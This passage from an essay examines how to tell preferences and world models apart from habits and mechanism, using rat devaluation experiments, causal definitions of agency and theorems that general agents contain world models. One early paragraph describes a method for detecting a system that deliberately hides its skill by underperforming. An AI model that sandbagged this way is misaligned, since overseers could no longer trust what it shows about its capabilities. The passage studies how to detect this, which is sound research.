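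Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry. A second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. They also suggest that looking inside a system might one day work better than watching its behaviour.

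Rajcic and Søgaard discuss another method, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, that tries to separate goals from capability. The researchers first measure what a system can do in controlled tests, and then compare its behaviour on a task with the best that a system with those capabilities could do. We could first give the chess player puzzles to find out how well she plays. If she solves hard puzzles and then misses easy checkmates against her niece, she is probably losing on purpose. But this assumes that she tried to solve the puzzles, and someone who wanted to hide her skill could fail those as well. We would find no such gap with the ball, because it rolls downhill in both the tests and the task.

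## A rat pressing a lever: habit and goal told apart by experiment

A hungry rat in a box learns to press a lever that delivers food. It may press because it expects food and wants it. Or the sight of the lever may have come to trigger pressing regardless of what follows, which psychologists call a *habit*. The rat behaves the same way in both cases until something about the food changes, so researchers change it to tell the two apart.

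### Spoiling the food away from the lever

Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, while the rats had no lever to press, the researchers let some of them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also had pellets and illness, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

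Psychologists call the procedure *outcome devaluation*. The empty lever in the last step is important because it prevents the rat from learning during the test. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed, tasted something disgusting and gradually stopped, without ever having expected anything. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the result requires the rat to know that pressing brings pellets, to judge the pellets by its current needs, and to use that judgement in deciding whether to press.

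Suppose that one press in ten brings a pellet, and that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat before the illness and −5 afterwards. A rat that works out the value of pressing from these two facts gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 before the illness and 0.1 × −5 = −0.5 after, so it has a reason to stop before pressing again. A rat with a habit stores only the strength of its tendency to press, say 1, which earlier rewards built up. The illness happened away from the lever, so it doesn't change that number. The tendency will fade as presses go unrewarded, but this happens in the comparison group too, so it can't explain a difference between the groups.

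The rat acts on a change before meeting its consequences, like the walker who hears that the footbridge has gone and takes the road without first trying the river. The rat also combines two facts it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty. It therefore has a world model by our definition, though a very small one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here. A perverse rat that hated pellets and always acted against its own wishes would also have pressed at first, and it would have stopped if the illness had somehow made it love them. But both rats' pressing depends on how they currently value pellets. The experiment can establish this dependence, but not whether a rat that presses likes pellets or hates them.

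### A value the rat has to taste

The value a rat has stored for a reward doesn't always reflect what has since happened to the rat. In later experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill once. They pressed less the next time they saw the lever only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the illness leaves a hidden link between the sucrose and feeling sick, and that the rat learns sucrose has become unpleasant only when it next tastes some.

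Robert Rescorla found evidence against this. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. He then made them ill after they ate one of the foods. The rats did less of whatever had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues thought the answer might depend on how close an action comes to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get sucrose. Half of the rats had the injection straight after the session, and the other half had it six hours later, too late for them to connect it with the sucrose. In the next day's test without sucrose, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected straight after the session performed the second less often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second.

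They interpret this to mean that actions right next to the food respond directly to cues associated with it, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat has experienced. If so, a drop in the earlier action is better evidence of a preference that works through a model. The model can also be out of date. A rat that has been ill but has not tasted the sucrose again keeps working for it, even though it will find the taste disgusting.

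Brain damage can also interfere with the stored value. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to a part of the cortex involved in taste still learned to press levers and pull chains for food. The researchers then devalued one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation on the rats' actions, but only in tests where no food arrived, presumably because the rats then had to rely on memory instead of taste.

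### From goal to habit

Adams showed in 1982 that moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it delivers is devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. De Wit and colleagues define a habit by this persistence. Depending on its location, brain damage in rats can impair either habitual or goal-directed control and spare the other, which suggests that two systems compete to control lever pressing.

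Repetition doesn't always produce a habit, though. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where food depends on the number of presses. The rats remained goal-directed with extended training, and apparently became more so. On interval schedules, which are also common, a press earns food only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns hardly any more food. According to one theory, habits form when an animal experiences this weak connection between effort and reward.

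A fluent action is also not necessarily a habit. Delamater's *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. By an overall measure, both groups were equally sensitive to devaluation. Similarly, a pianist who can play a piece without attending to each note can still decide not to play it.

Habits have proved surprisingly hard to produce in people in the laboratory. Before de Wit and colleagues published their results, only one experiment had shown that longer training produced habits in humans. Its participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Although they no longer wanted that snack, those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it more than those who had trained for one day.

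De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get an effect like this and failed every time. Two of those attempts repeated the snack experiment. In one of the others, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and some had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

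A failed devaluation can also look like a habit. If someone says she is full but would happily eat another crisp, she will keep pressing the key because she wants crisps. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) warn that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits this way. So it is safer to draw conclusions from a rat or person that stops pressing than from one that keeps pressing.

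### When pressing no longer brings the food

A companion test leaves the food as good as ever and changes what pressing does. The researcher may deliver food just as often whether or not the rat presses, or arrange things so that pressing prevents it. Psychologists call this *contingency degradation*. They measure the link between an action and an outcome by

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action).

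Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran the test in three preregistered experiments with a total of 254 people. During training, a key press earned coins with a probability of 0.6 in each one-second window, and not pressing earned nothing, so Δ*P* was 0.6. In the test, pressing still paid with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now paid with a probability of 0.9, so Δ*P* was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed in every window could expect 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed, 108.

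The participants had practised one response in four times as many blocks as another. If practice makes habits, they should have found the more practised response harder to give up. In the largest experiment, they pressed in about 91% of windows for both responses during training. In the test, the rate fell to 40% for the more practised response and 38% for the other, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

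Some people did keep pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed pressing earned coins. Molinero and colleagues class these presses as goal-directed. These people resemble Guala's Tony, who went to the restaurant he liked less because he thought the other was closed.

Experiments that hurry people have been better at revealing habits. Molinero and colleagues describe one in which participants practised a set of responses extensively, then had to learn new ones. They fell back on the old responses when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. So people seem to form habits, but can usually override them if they have a moment to think.

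The companion test is weaker evidence of a model than devaluation, because the person or animal experiences the new arrangement during the test. A simple learner that repeats whatever was just rewarded would also stop pressing eventually, without knowing what pressing does. Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because a rat that has received food from a lever a thousand times has good reason to keep pressing for a while after the food stops.

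### Devaluing the bottom of a hill

On the hill with two valleys, a ball released at −0.50 settles in the shallower valley at −0.95. Suppose we try to spoil that resting place by carrying the ball there by hand and scorching it with a blowtorch every day for a week. When we release it again at −0.50, it still rolls to −0.95. Only damage to its shape could stop it, and then it would roll badly everywhere. The ball keeps no record of where it has ended up, so it has nothing that a bad experience could change.

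The thermostat is a less obvious case because it stores a target temperature, and turning the dial changes what it does later. Turning the dial from 20 to 15 arguably devalues a room at 20 degrees, but it does so by changing the target directly. In the rat experiment, the researchers instead give the rat a bad experience of the food and leave it to connect that with the lever. Suppose a faulty heater fills the house with fumes whenever the room reaches 20 degrees. The next time the room cools to 19.5, the thermostat will still turn the heater on, because it has no stored link from the heater to the warm room and its fumes, and no stored value for that outcome that could change.

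The thermostat that calculates when to start heating is a harder case, because it predicts the results of its actions. If its sensors showed that the heater had become weaker, it could start earlier. It shares with the rat a model of what its actions bring about, but it lacks the rat's ability to change what it values through experience, so it can't learn that a warm room has become bad.

### A definition of agents in the same spirit

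In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a general definition, similar to these tests, of agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. They mention a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything designed for the job, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

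Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*), but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it intended with probability *p* and on the opposite side otherwise. This gives its position (*X*). The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise, and the mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't (*U*). The causal diagram is a short chain:

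choice *D* → position *X* → cheese *U*

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer for the rules behind these variables:

slipperiness *p* → the mouse's rule for choosing ← location of the cheese *q*

To test whether these two arrows belong in the diagram, we can change *p* and *q*, let the mouse learn the new values, and watch its choices. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), because it can either reach the right side and find cheese there, or slip to the left and find cheese there instead. With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

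| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese turns right when the cheese is on the right. If we move the cheese to the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up going the opposite way from the one it chose, it turns left. If we do both, it turns right again. A toy mouse that always turns right does as well as the real one when we change neither thing or both, so we can tell them apart only by changing one.

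The method can also identify the mouse's goal. If we give the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If we instead put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to respond to the cheese's location either, because its choice no longer affects anything. From these results, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels *D* as a decision and *U* as the goal of that decision.

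We can describe the rat's case as a similar chain, in which pressing the lever produces pellets and the pellets benefit the rat. Contingency degradation changes the link between pressing and pellets, while devaluation changes the link between pellets and benefit.

The ball fails the test when its action no longer affects the outcome. Suppose its "choice" is whether it starts rolling left or right. Tilting the ground the other way changes that choice, which might look like adaptation. Now suppose a net catches the ball after an inch and always carries it to the same place. The mouse would stop caring which way it went, but the ball would still follow the slope, because its direction doesn't depend on where rolling that way leads.

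Kenton and colleagues require less than the devaluation test does in one respect. Their mouse has to become aware of a change, but it may do so through repeated trials under the new conditions. Given enough trials, a creature that learned only by trial and error would count as an agent, even if it could never have worked out what to do beforehand. For agents that adapt well to a wide range of changes, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) ties adapting more closely to having a causal model.

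The method's result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal, as though the mouse liked the right-hand square itself. The proof that the method finds the correct diagram assumes that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, which neither rats nor people do. The definition is a useful guide to what to vary, but anyone applying it to a real animal has to decide how much to allow for its mistakes.

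### Counting the designer

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and will leave it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known the heater would cool the room.

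Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most trained programs would act differently only if someone retrained them in a changed environment, so the paper counts the training process as an agent but generally not the program it produces. They accept that this may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

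This is partly right, because it explains why a thermostat looks purposeful although it contributes so little itself. But including the creator can make almost any artefact pass the test. A toymaker who builds a marble run would turn it upside down if marbles rolled uphill, so the marble run and the toymaker together adapt. The toymaker wants the marble to reach the tray, and would want this even if she had built nothing, but that doesn't show that the marble wants it too.

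We can similarly say that the thermostat's designers wanted warm rooms. It is harder to attribute the preference to anyone when a training process runs without supervision, since the process may respond to changes in the environment without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. The definition gives an answer for any system we choose, but no basis for choosing one.

An overtrained rat raises the same difficulty inside a single animal. In a short test where the lever delivers nothing, the rat keeps pressing even though the pellets have been made nasty. If the lever delivered the nasty pellets for a week, we would expect it to stop. Whether we count the rat as adapting therefore depends on whether we give it enough time to learn to replace the old habit. The rat does this retraining itself, without a designer, which seems a good reason to treat it differently from the thermostat.

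### Can a habit express a preference?

One objection to the whole approach is that habits often express preferences too. A man who has put milk in his tea for forty years reaches for the jug without thinking, but he still prefers his tea with milk. He formed the habit because he liked the taste, and it still gets him what he likes.

Our starting definition of a preference, a ranking that guides what a system does, supports the objection. A rat with a strong tendency to press the lever and a weaker one to wander off has such a ranking, though it ranks actions instead of outcomes. The definition doesn't require a ranking of outcomes, and we can hardly add that requirement just because the devaluation test is about outcomes.

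The test could also miss a real preference. If a rat enjoyed pressing levers for its own sake, as some people enjoy knitting, it would keep pressing after it stopped wanting the food, and we would call this a habit.

But a habit can outlast the preference that produced it. Suppose the man's doctor tells him that milk is making him ill, and he comes to find the taste revolting. The next morning he pours milk into his tea anyway, notices, and tips the tea down the sink. It would be odd to say that he preferred tea with milk as he poured. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing the lever but leaves the pellets uneaten gives us conflicting evidence about whether it likes them, and its refusal to eat seems the better guide.

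I think the test therefore picks out one kind of preference, for an outcome that the animal represents and can revalue. Passing it is strong evidence of such a preference, but an animal that fails may still have preferences of another kind. A habit can count as a preference in a weaker sense as long as it still serves what the animal wants, or would at least fade if it stopped doing so. The ball doesn't have a preference even in this weaker sense, because it didn't start rolling downhill as a result of earlier good outcomes, and bad outcomes won't make it stop.

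## An AI agent that can reach many goals: when a world model is required

The rat's world model covers one lever and one kind of food, which is enough for a rat in a box. A household robot that has to do whatever its owner asks seems to need more. A theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) implies that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it succeeds well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. It also implies that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The theorem counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent machines could do without such models because the world is its own best model and a machine can keep looking at it.

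Richens, Abel and colleagues first wrote that general agents "are" world models. In a revised version, *General agents contain world models* (2025), they replaced "are" with the more cautious "contain".

### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states. The agent can always see which state it is in and has at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability, *P*ₛₛ′(*a*), and the agent can reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of approximately correct values for these probabilities. Anyone with these values could predict the results of any plan, so this fits our definition too.

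The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for an engineer, but if engineers are rarely around, it may do better to attempt the repair.

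No real agent always makes the best choice, so Richens and colleagues allow it a *failure rate* δ, which is their version of what the field calls regret. It limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent:

chance that the agent reaches the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best possible robot would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, ours has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal up to some depth *n*. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but nothing else about how it works or how it learned.

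Richens and colleagues proved that, for any *n* above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) of each probability, with

|*P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)| ≤ √[ 2*P*ₛₛ′(*a*)(1 − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose a robot gets through a stiff door on 80% of its pushes, and its failure rate is at most 0.2 for goals up to depth 41. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the bottom is 40 × 0.8 = 32, so the error is at most √0.01 = 0.1 and the estimate must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. If the failure rate is still at most 0.2 for goals up to depth 161, the error is at most 0.05. If the failure rate at that depth is 0.8, the error is still at most 0.1, so an agent that often fails at long tasks still needs a fairly accurate model.

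The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the limit on the error at depth 41 would be about 0.008, eight times the probability of the door opening, so the robot could treat the door as permanently shut.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Here is how it would go for the door. We tell the robot to push the door 20 times in all, coming back after each attempt, and give it two ways to succeed. It can start by turning left and then get through at most *k* times, or start by turning right and then get through more than *k* times. Its first move shows which it has chosen. We then ask again with a different *k*. (Each attempt counts as two subgoals, getting to the door to push it and getting the right result, so with the first move the depth is 41.)

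| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20% | 80% | Right |
| 15 | 37% | 63% | Right |
| 16 | 59% | 41% | Left |
| 17 | 79% | 21% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at 16, and 16/20 gives the probability of 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must also switch at 16. Turning left at 15 would succeed at most 37% of the time, while turning right could succeed 63% of the time, so the robot needs a success rate of at least 0.8 × 63%, or about 50%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 15 to 17, which gives an estimate between 0.75 and 0.85. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

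The odds made no difference to where the ball rolled, so we couldn't discover how it would rank gambles. The robot's choices do follow the odds, and they could hardly do so reliably at every door and for every *k* unless the robot contained information about the odds.

The procedure also assumes that we know what the robot is trying to do. With the chess player, we knew the rules and her moves, and wanted to find her goal. Richens and colleagues instead start with the goal and the behaviour, and work out the model. If the robot always did the opposite of what we asked, the assumption would be false and our estimate of the door would be worthless.

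Other researchers have since dropped some of the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail proved a version for agents that choose partly at random. His result applies only if the agent's failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin for its first move would win half of the bets above on average, whatever the odds. Its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, yet nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices.

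Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully see which state they are in. Even if all states look the same, an agent that does well enough must still know the probabilities, because its goals refer to the real states, and it may reach a goal without noticing. He finds this result somewhat counterintuitive. If the goals were only about what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, seek only a model of what the agent will observe, and assume that experimenters can restart it and put it in a similar position again.

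### Experiments with recovered models

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then used a simpler set of bets to recover a model from each agent's choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

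| Training steps | Bets up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. Deeper bets more than halved the error for the best-trained agents and barely changed it for the worst-trained. This makes sense if the bets reveal an agent's estimates of the probabilities. An agent with only 500 steps of experience has poor estimates, and deeper bets don't improve them.

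These agents already had a world model, though. Richens and colleagues built them to estimate the probabilities from experience and plan with the estimates. The experiment shows that the procedure can find a model we know is there, but it doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

A later experiment is better evidence for that. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn only *Q-values*, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Researchers usually call such agents model-free. If an agent learns a maze with a single exit, the value of a place depends only on its distance from the exit. When two rooms are equally far from the exit, you can't tell from the values which of them a corridor leads to. If the agent is also trained to reach other places, the values it learns for those goals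 usually differ between the two rooms.

Letcher and colleagues extracted a world model from a trained agent by searching for the transition probabilities that best fitted its Q-values. In a small world of four rooms, one goal was enough for an almost perfect model when each move had a certain outcome, but they used 4 goals when wind disturbed the agent and 20 when the agent sometimes teleported. They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four positions and extracted a model from it. A new policy trained entirely inside that model was close to the best possible at reaching particular speeds, though the original agent had trained only on positions. The method requires access to an agent's Q-values, so it can't be used by someone who can only observe the agent's behavior.

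### Immediate goals, and the ball

If the goal depth is 1, the error bound divides by zero and so sets no limit on the error. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or whether short-sighted agents can do without a world model, Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. A myopic robot that wants to be through a door after one move only has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It will push whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Even perfect choices therefore put no limits on any single probability, so a myopic agent doesn't need a world model.

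The ball is more limited than a myopic agent, which can aim for whichever next state we name, because we can't give the ball a goal at all. If we release it at −0.50 on the hill with two valleys, it ends in the shallower valley even when the goal we choose is the deeper one. Something that could climb the low rim would reach the deeper valley, so the ball's failure rate for this goal is 1, and the theorem doesn't apply. More generally, the theorem doesn't cover systems that reach a single end state by local steps.

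A thermostat doesn't need a world model, even though we can set it to many temperatures. Without one, a programmable thermostat can bring the room to 20 degrees, then 15, then 22, which is a goal of depth 3. A long sequence of subgoals therefore isn't enough to require a world model. The maintenance robot needs one because, unlike the thermostat, it has to choose at the start between two courses of action, and the better choice depends on how likely each is to work.

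### From competence to a model

The theorem that general agents must have world models doesn't show that preferences require them, even if general agents also have preferences. It assumes competence at many goals, and a creature can want something without being competent at much. If the thirsty animal that finds water by smell has no world model, the theorem implies that it would do badly at most other tasks, but doesn't settle whether it wants to drink.

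The theorem is about capability, and its agents don't need preferences of their own. Our robot tries to get through the door more than 16 times because we asked it to, and it would try for the opposite if we asked for that instead. Between requests it still has a model of how the door behaves, but it may not be trying to bring anything about. So having a model is not enough for having a preference either. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, could have an excellent model and no preference about the things it predicts.

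The result may still help explain why wants and world models so often occur together. An animal has to pursue different goals in the same surroundings, such as finding food one day and escaping a predator the next, and a mistake may kill it before it can learn by trial and error. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals that have to succeed at the first attempt would need world models. Animals with many changing wants would then tend to have models, even if wanting something isn't the same as having a model.

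Coping with new goals also takes less knowledge than coping with a changed world. Suppose a robot knows that a lamp and a fan always come on together, but not which switches on the other. It can plan well in that house, but if someone removes the lamp, it can't tell whether the fan will still work. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that adapts to such changes, like Kenton's mouse on the ice, needs causal knowledge that an agent with only varied goals doesn't need.

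It isn't clear how many real agents meet the theorem's conditions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that for an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current state, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth. But it means we can't expect such an agent's model to become as accurate as we like just by considering deeper goals.

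Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops on the web has to know what happens when it logs in, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. For a transition that passes their test, they prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

For our door, with δ at 0.2, this gives 0.073 at depth 41, which is better than the original 0.1. At depth 161 it gives 0.058, which is worse than the original 0.05, because the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so a tester can use it only for facts she already knows. Still, the paper's agent, which knows some parts of its world well and others badly, seems more realistic than one with a uniformly good model.

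### Whether the agent consults its model

Two robots can make identical choices about the door in different ways. One stores the number 0.8 and calculates the odds of each bet. The other stores a list of twenty answers, right for *k* from 0 to 15 and left for *k* from 16 to 19. The list doesn't contain 0.8, but we can recover 0.8 from either robot's choices by the same method. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They don't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

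All the robot's apparent knowledge would be in its list of first moves, which would not have to be very long. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and twenty answers for each makes 40,000. After its first move, the robot could wander at random, because the goals have no time limit and, as Cifuentes notes, it would eventually come back to the door.

But such a robot would be good only at the bets in the proof. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth *n* with two alternatives grows roughly as 2 raised to the product of 2*n*, the number of states and the number of actions. For depth 10 in the same environment, that is 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 603 digits. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each of these goals, so an agent that did well at nearly all of them would have to work out its answers from something far smaller, most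 obviously a stored model. This is a reason to expect a stored model, but it depends on memory limits, which are not part of the theorem.

We could tell the two robots apart by tampering with them. If we change the stored 0.8 to 0.4, the first robot will switch at 8 instead of 16, so one change alters eight of its answers. We would have to rewrite all eight entries in the second robot to get the same effect. The stored number is like the thermostat's dial, except that it sets what the robot expects rather than what it aims for.

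Researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for activity that represents something, such as the position of pieces on a board. They alter that activity and see whether the network then moves as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to the alteration is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The risk seems smaller if the researchers test whether the network responds sensibly instead of assuming it will, since it might play on as if the board were unchanged.

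The general question, known in agent foundations as the *agent-like structure problem*, is whether anything that behaves like an agent must have separate parts for its model, goals and planning. The theorem answers only a small part of this question. It shows that the agent has a model in a weak sense, but it assumes the goal is given from outside and leaves open how the agent plans.

One argument suggests that an agent can perform well without keeping its world model separate from its planning. It compares two programs. The first finds the most accurate model it can, stores it, and then searches for the plan that works best in that model. The second stores only its current plan. At each step it generates some possible models, checks how well each fits the evidence, adjusts the plan to do better in those that fit well, and discards the models. Given unlimited time, the second program could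 arrive at the same plan as the first without ever storing a finished model. If every agent with separate parts has an equally successful counterpart that mixes modelling and planning, good behaviour can't guarantee that an agent has separate parts.

The second program's parts are arguably more separate than they look. It still checks models against evidence, which is modelling, and it keeps its plan apart from the models. It also has to generate new models whenever its goal changes, whereas the first program can reuse its stored model. With limited time and many goals, the first program's clearer separation would therefore be an advantage. This makes separate parts likely in some agents, but not necessary for behaving like an agent.

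### Goals as models of how the world should be

If an agent does have separate parts for its goals and its world model, the two may be the same type of thing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed this in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), where he suggested that a goal represents how the agent wants the world to be instead of how it thinks the world is. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know what a world model is. He is dissatisfied with defining a world model as something that generates predictions of observations. He compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which leaves out the disagreement and bargaining that produce them.

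Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow". A utility function scores every possible world, usually on a few simple features. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but she may be unable to score every cathedral that falls short of it. Ngo thinks that asking her to choose between a 30% chance of one flawed design and a 60% chance of another is asking the wrong question. She keeps moving towards her ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

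Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A schoolgirl who wants to run a large company can't steer towards that goal the way a chief executive steers the company. She first has to choose between very different plans. Ngo suggests she chooses the plan that best fits her idea of who she is, and that keeping up this self-image is itself a kind of steering. When a reader asked where such identities come from, the answer was that they have to fit earlier ones, and ultimately come from whatever the brain once rewarded.

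Another reader described a program that works a little like this. It learns from recordings of video games to predict what players do. Someone then tells it to assume that the player will win, and it makes the moves it would predict in that case. It plays reasonably well without a utility function. But it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win, because it doesn't model cause and effect and may copy moves that winners make only because they are already ahead.

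Under Ngo's proposal, a thermostat has about the smallest possible goal-model, a single target temperature that it compares with the current one. Minsky's Builder, which contains a description of a tower, would have a larger goal-model, and the ball would have none. The proposal also gives us a reason to doubt our starting definition of a preference as a ranking. If the architect can't say which of two flawed cathedrals is better, she has no complete ranking of cathedrals, but it would be strange to deny that she has a preference about what to build. One reader suggested that a goal-model can sometimes yield a ranking, perhaps a partial one, for the choices an agent faces.

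A model's content can't make it a goal. A historian studying a cathedral that burned down and an architect rebuilding it may have the same detailed picture of it, including a six-sided tower. If a visitor shows the historian that the tower had eight sides, she corrects her picture. If the builders put up an eight-sided tower, the architect keeps her picture and has them take the tower down. To find out whether a picture inside an AI agent is a belief or a goal, we would likewise have to see whether the agent changes the picture or the world when the two don't match.

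## A robot and a market: preferences not found inside the agent

Searching an AI agent for its goals assumes that they are inside it. *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) argues that preferences are not located inside the agent. Its simulated robot goes to the same one of two lights for many trials in a row and then switches to the other, although no part of the robot is dedicated to storing which light it prefers. Economics has had a similar puzzle since 1993, when Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a market with traders that bid at random. The market still produced nearly all the possible gains from trade, as if the traders had been trying to do well for themselves.

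### A network that adjusts itself

Iizuka and Di Paolo define a preference as the strength of an agent's commitment to a choice, and measure it by how well the choice survives disturbances. A preference should last but also be able to change.

They considered treating two behaviours as two attractors but decided against it, because only noise could then move the agent from one to the other, just as only shaking could get our ball over the rim between two valleys. They wanted the agent's own history to contribute to changes in its preferences, as if the ball gradually reshaped the hill by rolling.

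The robot is a disc with two motors on an endless flat plane. It has two sensors for light A and two for light B. Ten artificial neurons control it: four receive the sensors' signals, two drive the motors and four lie in between. Every neuron connects to every other, and the connections change as the robot moves around. If *s* is the firing rate of the neuron that sends a signal and *r* is the firing rate of the one that receives it, the strength *w* of the connection changes by

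Δ*w* = *η* × *s* × *p*(*r*)

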